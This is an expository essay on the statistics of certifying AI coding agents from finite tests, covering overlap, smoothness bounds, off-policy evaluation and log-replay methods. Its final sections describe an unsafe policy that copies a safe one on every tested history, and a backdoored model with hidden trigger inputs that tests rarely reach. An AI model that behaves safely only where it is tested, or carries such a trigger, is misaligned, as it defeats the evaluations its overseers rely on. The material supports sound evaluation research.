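Passing limits from one untested situation to another does not tighten the bound, because the distance through an intermediate situation is never shorter than the direct distance. Khan and colleagues can therefore write the bound as a simple formula. They also prove that no tighter bound is possible under the assumption, even with unlimited data from the covered region.

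Suppose that the coding agent's failure probability rises by at most 0.2 per unit of distance, and that the database episodes lie 0.5 units from the nearest tests. If those nearby tests have a failure rate of at most 0.1%, the rate with a live database is at most $0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.101$. The upper end for the whole deployment becomes

$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.101 \approx 0.006,$$

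or about 0.6% instead of 5.1%.

The formula uses the failure rate in the tests nearest to the database episodes, and the overall average may not be a good guide to it. If only 30 of the 3,000 episodes were that near, 30 clean runs would support a bound of only about 10% for them, and the upper end for the deployment would be 1.1%. The answer depends even more on $L$:

| Largest rise in failure probability per unit of distance ($L$) | Upper end of the deployment risk |
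| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 2 or more | 5.1% |

If the developers set $L = 0$, they are assuming that live databases make no difference. The smoothness assumption no longer tightens the worst-case bound when $L = 2$.

Khan and colleagues tested the method on records from Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site showed visitors featured articles at random and recorded their clicks. They pretended that Yahoo had followed a more selective rule, which never showed certain articles to visitors who seemed unlikely to click. They discarded the records that this rule would not have produced and used the remaining 10,086 to evaluate four less selective rules. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the cases had no overlap.

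With $L = 1$, the ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case ones. The researchers could check the estimates against the full random data. A fitted model that filled in the missing outcomes overestimated how many clicks the new rules would get. For the larger values of $L$, the ranges consistently overlapped with the 95% confidence intervals from the full data. This is encouraging, but overlap is a fairly easy test to pass, and clicks on news articles probably do vary smoothly with the kind of visitor.

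### Where would the 0.2 come from?

Data from the tested region can show that $L$ is too small, but never that it is large enough. If two tested situations are one unit apart and their failure rates differ by 0.3, then $L$ is at least 0.3. But as Khan and colleagues point out, the outcome may change much faster in the region nobody has observed.

Even the lower limit can be misleading in a modest sample. In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues treated 1,299 records from a standard yeast dataset as an entire population, so that they knew the true answer, and drew samples of various sizes from it. A value of $L = 2$ was too low, but it was consistent with the fitted model in 99.5% of trials with samples of 5,000. With samples of 10,000, it was consistent in only about 11%, because the larger samples produced steeper fitted curves.

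The distance between a sandbox and a live database is also a judgement. In the running example, only the product of $L$ and this distance matters. The developers are therefore assuming that access to a live database adds at most 10 percentage points to the failure rate. Stating the assumption this way makes it easier to debate, and makes it clear that the 3,000 episodes do not support it.

One reason to doubt smoothness here is that permissions are often all-or-nothing, such as whether an agent can delete a customer's records. Changing a single setting may raise the chance of real damage from zero to something substantial, and if that change is tiny under the distance measure, no reasonable $L$ will allow for the jump. Khan and colleagues give a similar warning about categorical covariates, where outcomes may be smooth only with a large $L$. They also note that with very many covariates,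 most points are far apart and the bounds become loose.

Their advice is that developers start from the risk they would accept and calculate the $L$ they would need, rather than choose $L$ in advance. If a customer will tolerate a 1% deployment risk from the coding agent, the developers need $L$ to be at most 0.36, which for these database episodes means a rise of at most 18 percentage points. They can then ask people who know about databases and agents whether a larger rise is plausible.

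Khan and colleagues also describe monotonicity, an assumption that requires only an ordering. In medicine, a researcher might assume that patients with higher risk scores do worse on average. For the coding agent, developers could build deliberately difficult tests, with fake databases, vague instructions and broken passwords, and assume that real database work is no more dangerous than these tests. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate with live databases below 0.3%, and the upper end for the deployment would be about 0.11%. Stress tests rely on this reasoning. The assumption needs no distance measure, but it fails if the real databases contain a hazard that the test designers did not think of.

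### Leaving out the difficult cases

Researchers often respond to missing overlap by narrowing the question. They drop the kinds of patient the data do not cover, which statisticians call trimming, and report the effect for everyone else. Zivich and colleagues also suggest changing the plan under study, for example by asking what would happen if everyone who can take the treatment did. The developers of the coding agent could likewise claim a failure rate below 0.1% for ordinary work only. That claim would be sound, and especially useful if they could also restrict the agent to such work.

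Readers may mistakenly apply the narrower answer to the original question. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues simulated HIV trials that enrolled only patients whose CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, was 300 or below. They wanted to estimate the treatment's effect in a population with no such limit. When they dropped everyone above 300 from that population, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect for the full population in at most 2% of the simulated studies. The trimmed analysis was correct for patients at or below 300, but it would give doctors no guidance on whether to treat those above 300.

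Another way to restore overlap is to keep all the cases and ignore the feature that separates them. If the analyst leaves out the CD4 count, patients inside and outside the trial look comparable. This assumes that the effect of treatment does not depend on the CD4 count. In the simulations the effect did depend on it, and the intervals contained the true value in 0% to 17% of studies. Developers do the same when they quote one failure rate for "coding tasks" and apply it to tasks with a live database. They are in effect choosing $L = 0$ in the table above, usually without saying so.

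### Extending a fitted model

The most common approach is to fit a statistical model to the recorded cases and use it to predict the others. The software will produce a number for any case. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) gives the example of a model in which one more year of education adds $1,000 to a person's annual income. The same model implies that 50 more years would add $50,000.

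King and Zeng's main concern is the less obvious cases. Two models may fit the data equally well and still disagree about a distant case. If both are Lipschitz, with constants $L_1$ and $L_2$, and agree near the centre of the data, then at a distance $D$ from there they can differ by up to

$$(L_1 + L_2)\,D.$$

This is an upper limit on the disagreement, so the models may happen to agree far from the data. But the farther a case is from the data, the less the data constrain how much the models can differ. King and Zeng conclude that choosing the model more carefully will not help, because there are no observations in that region to compare the candidates with. Ordinary confidence intervals do not reveal the problem, because they assume that the model is correct.

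The coding agent's results are an extreme example of this. A flat line at zero fits its 3,000 clean episodes perfectly, but so does a curve that stays at zero until the agent gets access to a live database and then jumps to 30%.

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues tested extrapolation in two sets of simulations. The straight-line trend among patients in the trial continued beyond the CD4 limit in one set and bent in the other. With 1,000 patients in the trial, the 95% intervals from extrapolation contained the true value 95% of the time when the trend continued and 7% of the time when it bent. Data from inside the limit could not have shown the analyst which case applied.

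Flexible machine-learning methods do not remove the difficulty. Wang, He and Hahn (2022), in *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference*, studied models built from decision trees, which predict the same constant value however far a case lies beyond the data. The standard versions give intervals that are much too narrow for such cases. When they increased the training data from 50 to 500 cases in one simulation, the standard methods' intervals contained the truth less often outside the range of the data. Their own method's intervals widen with distance from the data and contained the truth close to the intended 90% of the time. For treatment effects, they state that the method depends on the effect not changing abruptly where overlap ends.

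King and Zeng show how to recognise risky predictions before making them. They check whether a case lies inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every observation. For a single variable, this is the range from the lowest value to the highest. They applied the check to a widely used dataset on political systems, asking what would happen if every full democracy became an autocracy and every autocracy a full democracy. For 71.6% of the 5,814 records, each covering one country in one year, the change produced a case outside the hull, so predicting its outcome required extrapolation. Poland becoming an autocracy in 1990 was inside the hull, but Canada becoming one in 1996 was outside it, because no autocracy in the data was similar enough to Canada.

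The check becomes less useful as the number of variables grows. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) points out that the hull criterion is hard to satisfy even with a moderate number of covariates. For a coding agent, nearly every new task would probably fall outside the hull of the tests, so the check would give developers little help in deciding what to worry about. Political scientists raised a related objection, that such measures are too conservative. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), King and Zeng accept that this may be true of their measures if their critics' assumptions hold, but add that data cannot test those assumptions and that researchers are usually unsure of them.

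### Using knowledge from outside the data

Researchers who know something about the uncovered cases can do better than assuming the worst case or extrapolating blindly. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues show this with real HIV data. A trial from the early 1990s compared two-drug with one-drug treatment, and its 276 women had CD4 counts between 124 and 771. The researchers wanted to know the effect among 1,932 women in a separate study, whose counts ranged from 0 to 1,972. About 71% of these women had counts within the trial's range.

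For that 71%, the estimated benefit of the second drug was 78 cells per cubic millimetre after 20 weeks. Extending a fitted model to all the women gave a benefit of 51, with a 95% interval from −47 to 150, so the second drug might have been harmful. Based on earlier drug studies, the researchers then assumed that the effect outside the trial's range was no worse than −20, and no better than 150 for women with low counts or 100 for women with high counts. With these limits, the average for the whole group had to lie between 50 and 94, or between 23 and 120 after allowing for sampling error, which excluded harm.

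Like the coding agent's calculation, this one combines an estimate for the covered share with a range for the uncovered share. The range is narrower because pharmacology supplied limits that the trial could not. A sceptic who thinks the second drug might be far more harmful at very low CD4 counts would reject the lower limit of −20 and get a wider range. To narrow the 5.1% in the same way, the developers would need outside evidence about how often agents damage live databases, such as incident records from similar agents already in use. They would also need a reason to think their own agent is similar enough.

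## Can records of one decision-maker be used to judge another?

Incident records from similar agents describe what those agents chose to do. The 3,000 test episodes will have the same limitation once the developers replace the model inside the coding agent. Off-policy evaluation tries to correct for the difference between the policy that produced the records (the recorded policy) and the one the developers want to judge (the target policy). It is attractive when running the target policy would be dangerous or expensive. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) gives the example of a new policy for flying a helicopter, which may crash the helicopter.

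### Importance weights

Suppose a coding agent makes a single decision, either to delete some old files at once or to ask the user first. The recorded agent asked 90% of the time and deleted at once 10% of the time. The new agent would do each half the time. A plain average of the recorded outcomes would give immediate deletion too little influence, so the developers multiply each outcome by an importance weight:

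$$w(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{recorded}}(a)},$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that a policy takes action $a$. Immediate deletion gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and asking gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Say that 1,000 records include 100 immediate deletions, two of which destroyed something the user needed, and that asking never did any harm. The estimated harm rate for the new agent is then 2 × 5/1,000, or 1%.

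This is the same correction used for too few snowy test drives, applied to actions instead of weather. It fails in the same way if the recorded agent never deleted files at once, because the weight is 0.5/0, which is undefined.

Li, Munos and Szepesvári worked out how well any method could do in one-step problems like this. They used the minimax error, which is the mean squared error of the best method in the environment that suits it worst. Let average outcomes lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and let $B$ be any set of actions. Write $\pi(B)$ for the probability that the target policy picks an action from $B$, and $p_{B,n}$ for the probability that $n$ records contain no such action. Then

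$$\text{minimax error} \;\ge\; \frac14 \max\!\left(R_{\max}^2\,\max_B \pi(B)^2\,p_{B,n},\;\; \frac{V_1}{n}\right), \qquad V_1 = \sum_a \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(a)^2}{\pi_{\text{recorded}}(a)}\,\sigma^2(a),$$

where $\sigma^2(a)$ is the variance of the outcomes of action $a$. The quantity $V_1/n$ is ordinary sampling noise, which shrinks as records accumulate. The expression with $p_{B,n}$ comes from missing actions. If the recorded policy never takes an action in $B$, then $p_{B,n}$ equals 1 however large $n$ is, and the error never falls below $R_{\max}^2\pi(B)^2/4$.

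For the agent that never deleted files immediately, $R_{\max}$ is 1 and $\pi(B)$ is 0.5, so the mean squared error is at least 1/16, which corresponds to an error of 25 percentage points. The worst-case bounds for missing cases give the same figure, because immediate deletions could add anywhere from 0 to 50 points to the new agent's harm rate, and a guess at the middle of that range can be off by 25 points.

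Li, Munos and Szepesvári show that importance weighting can be arbitrarily worse than averaging the outcomes of each action and combining the averages in the target policy's proportions. With $K$ possible actions and no more than $\sqrt{K}$ records, there is always some target policy that no method can evaluate accurately. A language-model agent's actions are pieces of text, so $K$ is astronomically large, and the agent's developers have to assume that similar commands have similar results.

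### Why long tasks are harder

A coding agent takes many steps, and the number of steps in a task is its horizon. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard extension, which multiplies the ratios from all $H$ steps:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{recorded}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action taken there.

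Suppose the target policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the recorded policy takes that same action half the time. The two policies overlap very well at any single step, but the probability that the recorded policy matches the target for all 20 steps of an episode is $(1/2)^{20}$, or about one in a million. Matching episodes get a weight of 1,048,576 and all others get zero. A set of 3,000 recorded episodes has a 0.3% chance of containing a match. If it contains none, the estimated number of failures is zero, whatever the target policy would really do. By the rule of three, the developers would need about 3 million episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one match.

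The variance of the weight in this example roughly doubles with each step. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, explain why such growth is common. The logarithm of the weight is a sum of $H$ terms, so by the central limit theorem it approximately follows a bell curve whose variance is proportional to $H$. The variance of the weight itself therefore grows exponentially with $H$, a problem researchers call the curse of horizon.

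An error bar calculated from the records can be small even when the estimate is worthless. In a worked example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the true variance is 2.8 at 4 steps, 256 at 16 steps and 5.8 billion at 64. But when the variance is estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes, the figure for 64 steps is lower than the one for 32, which is impossible for the true variance. The sample misses most of the variance because it comes from huge weights on episodes too rare to appear there.

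Importance weights can be far more extreme for language-model agents. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured them on four benchmarks, including online shopping and simulated household tasks. When the new agent chose half its actions at random, the weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Importance sampling tended to rank variants of the agent in the wrong order, and its estimates had an average rank correlation of −0.61 with the variants' true performance.

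Several refinements can reduce the variance. Jiang and Li's doubly robust method first predicts the result with a fitted model, then uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. The estimate is right on average even if the model is poor, and varies less if the model is good. Another method weights an outcome at step 5 by only the first five ratios, since later actions cannot have affected it. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) proved in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that this does not always lower the variance.

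### Joining episodes at shared states

Whole-episode weighting discards any episode that departs from the target policy even once. This wastes data if the departure has no lasting effect. For example, an agent might take a different action at step 3 but by step 5 reach a state that the target policy would also have reached. Everything from step 5 onward is still evidence about the target policy.

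Xie, Ma and Wang's method uses this evidence. It estimates how often the target policy would be in each state at each step, then weights the recorded outcomes by the ratio of that frequency to the frequency in the records. Their bound on the mean squared error grows with the cube of the horizon. Doubling the horizon from 20 to 40 steps multiplies that cube by 8, but it multiplies the variance of whole-episode weights by about a million in the half-the-time example.

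The method requires the records to include, with some minimum frequency, every state that the target policy reaches. The analyst must also observe the state, and the state must contain everything that affects what happens next. Xie and colleagues note that Jiang and Li had already shown that no method can avoid exponential growth in general if the state is the entire history.

This is a serious obstacle for language-model agents, because the model's next action can depend on every earlier command and output in its context. Two episodes that diverge at step 3 will rarely have identical contexts again. Developers could define a coarser state, such as the current files and whether the software passes its tests, but this assumes that the rest of the history makes no difference.

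### When the model has the right form

When there are too many states to count, researchers usually describe each situation with $d$ numerical features and fit a linear function of them to predict the value of an action. That value is the total reward expected from then until the end of the task. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) asked whether this works when the conditions look ideal.

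They assumed that the fitted model has the correct form, so that for every policy the true value is exactly linear in the features. This is realizability. They also assumed feature coverage, meaning that the data vary in every direction of the feature space, and they made this variation as even as it can possibly be. In a one-step task, ordinary regression would then give accurate answers even for situations unlike the data. But in a task of $H$ steps, Wang, Foster and Kakade proved that any method can need on the order of

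$$\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^{H}$$

samples to estimate a policy's value with any useful accuracy. Leaving out constant factors, ten features would mean about 10 million samples for 10 steps and 95 trillion for 20.

The proof uses an artificial environment with $d/2$ ordinary states and one special state at each step. The data cover the ordinary states evenly but never include the special state. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features divided by $\sqrt{d/2}$. Because value is linear in the features, the special state must be worth $\sqrt{d/2}$ times as much as an ordinary one. One of the actions in an ordinary state leads to the special state at the next step, so any difference in value at the last step grows by a factor of $\sqrt{d/2}$ at each earlier step.

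The data from two versions of this environment differ only in the last reward in an ordinary state. In one version, that reward is a fair coin toss between 1 and −1, and the target policy is worth 0. In the other, the coin is slightly biased, with an average reward of $(d/2)^{-H/2}$, and the policy is worth 1. With ten features and ten steps, the biased coin gives a reward of 1 about 50.016% of the time, and it takes millions of tosses to tell it from a fair one. Regression is subject to the same amplification because it works backwards from the last step and multiplies the error carried over by $\sqrt{d/2}$ at each step.

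Unlimited data would reveal the bias, so the policy's value is identified here, but estimating it accurately would take an impossibly large amount of data. Real features are unlikely to be this unhelpful. Still, a developer cannot conclude from a correct model and varied data alone that the estimate is sound.

### Two lanes that look the same

Agents often act without seeing everything that matters. In *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, Jajoo (2026) shows how badly this can limit what we can learn from records, using an example small enough to follow completely.

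An agent moves along a corridor with two lanes that look identical to it. At each step it can continue in its current lane, take an upper gate into the upper lane, or take a lower gate into the lower lane. At the end it receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in the upper lane and 3/4 in the lower lane, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator knows everything about this setup except which lane the agent enters if its first action is to continue.

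The target policy always continues, so it stays in whichever lane it first enters, and its average reward is either 1/4 or 3/4. The recorded policy chooses among the three actions with equal probability at the first step. At each later step, it takes one action with probability 2/3 and each of the other two with probability 1/6. The more likely action is to continue if it has never used a gate, and otherwise to repeat the latest gate it used.

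If an episode includes a gate, the last gate determines the final lane, and the episode would look the same whichever lane the first action led to. Only an episode without gates is informative. The share of such episodes is

$$p_H = \frac13\left(\frac23\right)^{H-2}.$$

Each extra step removes a third of the remaining usable episodes, so the number of episodes the evaluator needs grows in proportion to $(3/2)^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. The table gives the number needed to estimate the target policy's average reward to within 1/8 with 90% probability.

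| Steps | Informative episodes | Episodes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 in 7 | 43 |
| 8 | 1 in 34 | 219 |
| 12 | 1 in 173 | 1,110 |
| 16 | 1 in 876 | 5,618 |
| 20 | 1 in 4,434 | 28,441 |
| 24 | 1 in 22,445 | 143,982 |

In every row, the evaluator has about six informative episodes on average. These figures are for the best possible method, which discards every episode with a gate and counts the rewards in the rest. Jajoo proved the result, checked the main proofs by computer, and simulated 512 datasets at each of the six horizons. The method failed in 8.6% to 10.2% of the datasets, close to the intended 10%.

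As a control, Jajoo ran the target policy itself, and seven episodes were enough at any horizon because every one was informative. In another control, the recorded policy stayed the same but the evaluator could see the lane at the second step, and four episodes were enough.

The original records look excellent by the usual measures. Every action has a probability of at least 1/6 at every point, and the agent is in each lane at least a third of the time. The recorded policy's later actions are also good clues to which lane the agent is in. All these measures stay within fixed limits however long the corridor is. In 2025, Yuheng Zhang and Nan Jiang conjectured that conditions of this kind are not enough when the recorded policy depends on its history. The conditions describe where the agent is now, but the target policy's reward depends on how the agent got there. If the analyst adds "has never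 used a gate" to the description of the state, the missing coverage becomes obvious, because that state becomes rarer at every step.

Jajoo says that this is a worst case and does not represent typical navigation tasks. But something similar could happen with a coding agent. Suppose the old version often restored the files from a clean copy partway through a task, and the new version never does. Restoring the files would usually erase the effects of an early mistake. The old episodes would then contain little evidence of how much damage the same mistake would do under the new version, even if the old version had made it hundreds of times.

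### When records are good enough

Records of one policy work well for judging another if the two are nearly the same. If they choose the same action 99% of the time, 82% of recorded 20-step episodes follow the policy being judged at every step, but only 13% of 200-step episodes do. Old logs are therefore much more useful for evaluating a small patch to an agent than a new model, and more useful for short tasks than long ones.

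For linear models, Wang, Foster and Kakade give two conditions that prevent the amount of data needed from growing exponentially with the number of steps. The first is a small distribution shift. Their bound on the squared error is multiplied at each step by a factor that depends on the shift. Over twenty steps, a factor of 1.1 multiplies the bound by about 7, and a factor of 2 multiplies it by about a million. The second condition is policy completeness, which requires that the values implied for one step by any linear prediction of value at the next step also be linear in the features. This is a much stronger assumption than that the true value is linear, and it is hard to check. Jiang and Li note that the bias from a model of the wrong form is generally difficult to measure from data.

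The right measure of coverage also depends on the method. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest measure, which compares how often each combination of state and action occurs under the target policy with how often it occurs in the data, and takes the largest ratio. Under completeness, a linear method needs much less coverage, because the data only have to cover the direction of the target policy's average features. Amortila and colleagues prove that, without completeness, the error has a bound proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where the coverage number $C$ also depends on how the features change from one step to the next. A developer who reports that the logs have "good coverage" should therefore say which measure they used and what else they assumed.

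Sometimes the sensible course is to collect a little new data. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, combine existing logs with a limited number of targeted trials. They direct the trials towards situations that the target policy visits often and the logs cover poorly. They measure the mismatch as

$$\Psi = \sum_{s,a} \frac{d_{\text{target}}(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)},$$

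where $d_{\text{target}}$ and $q$ are the frequencies of each combination of state and action under the target policy and in the combined data. $\Psi$ equals 1 for a perfect match and grows without limit as the data miss something the target policy does. The trials also have to reach each situation through a possible sequence of actions. In two simulated environments and a driving study based on real Waymo logs, this gave more accurate estimates than logs alone or other ways of choosing trials. The trials still carry whatever risk the new policy's actions carry, unless the developers can run them in a sandbox.

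Liu, Xiong and colleagues avoid new trials by training a simulator on the logs and running the new agent inside it. The simulator's rankings of agents had an average correlation of 0.82 with their real performance, compared with 0.48 for the best of five classical methods. This is promising, but five of the six comparisons each involved only five variants of an agent. A correct ranking also doesn't provide the failure rate, which a safety claim needs.

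### A log of 7,200 episodes

Software developers can often save the state of a test environment and restart from it. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to evaluate proposed changes to an agent. It searches each logged episode for the first step where the changed agent would act differently.

If the new decision-maker would have made the same choice as the original at every step, the logged outcome applies to both. If a different choice would have ended the episode, the developers take the harm up to that step from the log and state in advance how they will count an early end. If the episode would have continued along a new path, the log usually has no record of what follows, so the developers need similar logged cases, a rerun from the step where the choices differ, or worst-case bounds.

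Even for episodes that end early, what can be certified depends on what the log records. In one test, Zhao and colleagues could certify that harm would occur in at most 6.4% of episodes if the log recorded the step at which harm happened. If it recorded only whether harm happened, they could certify no limit lower than 15.9%, because they could not tell whether the harm came before or after the early end. More episodes with the same incomplete records would not have resolved this.

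In the main experiment, a coding agent produced 7,200 episodes in a sandbox, and harm meant breaking one of the sandbox's rules. Zhao and colleagues considered two changes, one that would alter the course of 14% of the episodes and another that would alter 41%. They had decided beforehand to approve a change if they had 95% confidence that harm occurred in at most 25% of episodes and 95% confidence that the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks.

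| | Harm, from the log alone | Harm, with reruns | Harm, in live runs | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% | Reject |
| Change 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to decide either case, because both ranges include 25%. Zhao and colleagues then restored the sandbox to its saved state at each point of departure and ran only the rest of the episode. These reruns led to the same two decisions as testing the changes live. With the log already available, the reruns took 15% of the agent calls used in the full live tests, and about half of what a live test would have needed if its designers had known in advance how large to make it.

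This result is much better than one might expect from the exponential bounds, but it does not contradict them, because the bounds apply to fixed records and the reruns are new data from the changed system. Jajoo's control with seven episodes worked for the same reason.

The method assumes that nothing else about the system changes, that the agent does not know about the change, and that a restored run behaves like a live one. The starting state can greatly affect the results. In a test where one agent took over another's work, the harm rate was 11.5% in live runs, just under 12% when the second agent started from the saved handover, and 17.8% when it started in a clean workspace.

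Errors in restoring the state also limit what reruns can establish. If 40% of episodes are open and the harm rate measured in their restored runs could be off by 10 percentage points, the overall rate could be off by 4 points, so no number of reruns would be enough to certify a change whose true harm rate is less than 4 points below the ceiling.

Reusing logged episodes saves much less work when the model is replaced, as in the running example. When Zhao and colleagues tried a new model, it reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, so the developers would have to rerun every episode from the beginning. Even smaller changes affect more episodes when tasks are longer. In a separate log of 600 episodes, the share unaffected by a proposed change fell from 77% to 57% as episodes lengthened to 40 steps.

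A ceiling of 25% is also far higher than a customer would accept for destroyed data. To show a failure rate below 0.1% for a change that left 41% of episodes open, the developers would need about 1,200 clean reruns by the rule of three, even if the log had established that the other 59% were perfectly safe. The reruns would also start from states that the old agent reached in the sandbox, so they would not test work with live databases.

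## Can a safe and an unsafe system pass exactly the same tests?

Off-policy evaluation is a way to judge a policy that nobody has run. AI developers rarely have that problem, because they can run the model itself as often as their budget allows. But they can't test it in every situation where it will be used. They may be unable to reproduce a customer's live database, or they may not know that customers will connect one.

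To see which of the earlier difficulties remain, it helps to write out the probability of a whole history $h$, meaning everything the agent sees and does in an episode. If $o_t$ is what it sees at step $t$, $a_t$ is what it then does, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history so far, then

$$P(h) = \prod_t P(o_t \mid h_{t-1})\,\pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The factors $P(o_t \mid h_{t-1})$ describe the environment, and the factors $\pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t)$ describe the policy. When two policies act in the same environment, the environment's factors cancel and the importance weight is a product of ratios of action probabilities. When the same model runs in the tests and in use, the policy's factors cancel instead:

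$$w = \prod_t \frac{P_{\text{use}}(o_t \mid h_{t-1})}{P_{\text{test}}(o_t \mid h_{t-1})}.$$

The results about mismatched actions therefore no longer apply, as when Jajoo ran the target policy itself. The overlap condition and the worst-case bounds still apply because the environments can differ. Long tasks can still make the mismatch worse because the ratios multiply at every step.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, worked out what this costs a tester who may try the model on any input and wants its average score in several environments at once. In the worst case, $m$ environments take about $m$ times as many tests as one. If the environments overlap, a single set of tests can serve them all, and the number of tests needed is roughly proportional to

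$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)},$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the tests and $p$ is the environment they match worst. This has the same form as the mismatch $\Psi$ that Li, Bi and Ding calculated for states and actions. For the coding agent, 5% of real episodes involve a live database. If 1% of the test episodes did too, the sum would be 1.16, so the developers would need only about 16% more tests than with a perfect match. If one test episode in 10,000 did, they would need about 26 times as many. With none, the sum is infinite.

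### A safe policy and its unsafe copy

Liu compares two policies to show what an infinite mismatch means. A history is reachable if the tests have some chance of producing it. Let $B$ be a set of unreachable histories that come up in use. For the coding agent, $B$ could be every history where it has access to a live database. One policy is safe everywhere, and the other copies the first on every reachable history but does harm on every history in $B$.

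When both policies are tested, each possible first observation has the same probability under both, and so does each action that follows. The test environment responds to what has happened so far, so its next response also has the same probability in both cases, and the resulting history is again reachable. The same reasoning applies at every later step. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, writes this out with essentially the product formula above, in which every factor is the same for both policies, so every complete record has the same probability.

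Any rule for turning records into a verdict must then approve both policies equally often. If it approves the safe one 95% of the time, it approves the unsafe one just as often. Running more episodes, grading them better, or choosing them more cleverly from those the tests can reach doesn't change this.

In deployment, however, the safe coding agent has a risk of 0 and its unsafe copy has a risk of 5%. Any single estimate the developers give is therefore wrong by at least 2.5 percentage points for one of them. The worst-case range for an agent that never fails on ordinary work runs from 0 to 5% because a system is possible at each end.

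An unsafe system can pass the same tests as a safe one without trying to deceive anyone. In an example from Santos-Grueiro, an agent must cross a grid that contains deadly lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts the agent meets in use. A robust agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. A fragile agent relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails when they are missing. A third agent minimises its steps and cuts across the lava wherever guardrails are sparse. All three pass every test, and testers cannot tell from the records whether an agent is fragile or takes shortcuts to save steps.

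The same argument works against claims of ability. A table that stores only the right answers to the test questions would get full marks but fail on any other question.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem is easy to prove because its assumptions contain most of the conclusion. It assumes that the possible systems include two that behave identically in the tests but differently elsewhere, so the tests cannot tell them apart. People who accept the theorem can still disagree about a given AI system, since they may disagree about which systems are possible.

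### Bridge assumptions

For Liu's argument to hold, use must include histories that the tests cannot reach, and the testers must be unable to rule out the unsafe copy. Anyone who wants to certify a system from its tests has to deny one of these conditions, and a bridge assumption allows them to do so. Liu's examples are expanding what the tests can reach, restricting the structure of the possible systems, and using trusted evidence that does not come from behaviour.

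The developers of the coding agent could expand the tests by giving it a realistic copy of a customer's database, but they would still be assuming that it treats the copy as it would treat the original. Or they could restrict which systems they consider possible, as the smoothness assumption does. If live databases can add at most 10 percentage points to the failure rate, no agent can be harmless in every test and then destroy every live database it uses.

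The more possibilities a bridging assumption excludes, the more we can infer from tests about untested inputs. Wu and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose that every input is a string of bits, and that the system is known to fail whenever the number of 1s in some fixed set of positions is odd. If the set is empty, the system never fails. If it contains even one position, the system fails on exactly half of all inputs, and would pass twenty random tests only about once in a million attempts. Twenty clean tests are therefore excellent evidence that the system never fails, even on the billions of inputs that nobody has tried.

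A vaguer assumption, such as that the system is simple, may help very little. Wu and colleagues show this by comparing a program that never fails with one that fails only on one run of consecutive inputs. The faulty program is barely more complicated, because it needs only two comparisons to check whether an input lies in the run. With 40-bit inputs, there are about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and even a million tests, chosen however the tester likes, can't reliably distinguish a program with no failing inputs from one with nearly 275,000.

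However, 275,000 failing inputs are only one in four million, which is well within what the rule of three allows after a million clean tests. The tests bound the average failure rate, but they cannot support a claim that the program never fails. People often make such claims about arithmetic or about obeying a rule.

### When the dangerous set is rare

Suppose instead that each test episode reaches $B$ with probability $\varepsilon$. The two policies can produce different records only if some episode reaches $B$. A tester therefore needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ episodes for a reasonable chance of telling them apart, and, by the rule of three, about $3/\varepsilon$ for a 95% chance of reaching $B$ at least once.

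The developers are worse off when the danger is more common in use than in the tests. Srivastava studies a model with a hidden switch. Certain inputs, called triggers, turn the switch on and raise the expected loss by $L$. (This $L$ has nothing to do with the smoothness constant.) On all other inputs the model behaves exactly like a safe one. A random test contains a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$, and an input in real use contains one with probability at least $\delta$. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the deployment risk from $m$ random tests has, for either the safe or the unsafe model, an average error of at least

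$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, no test contains a trigger, and either model could equally well have produced the record. The tester then has to give one estimate for two systems whose risks are at least $\delta L$ apart. The errors for the two systems must add up to at least $\delta L$, so they average at least $\delta L/2$. (Srivastava's formula has a 4 where this direct argument gives a 2, because the general method used in the proof is slightly wasteful.)

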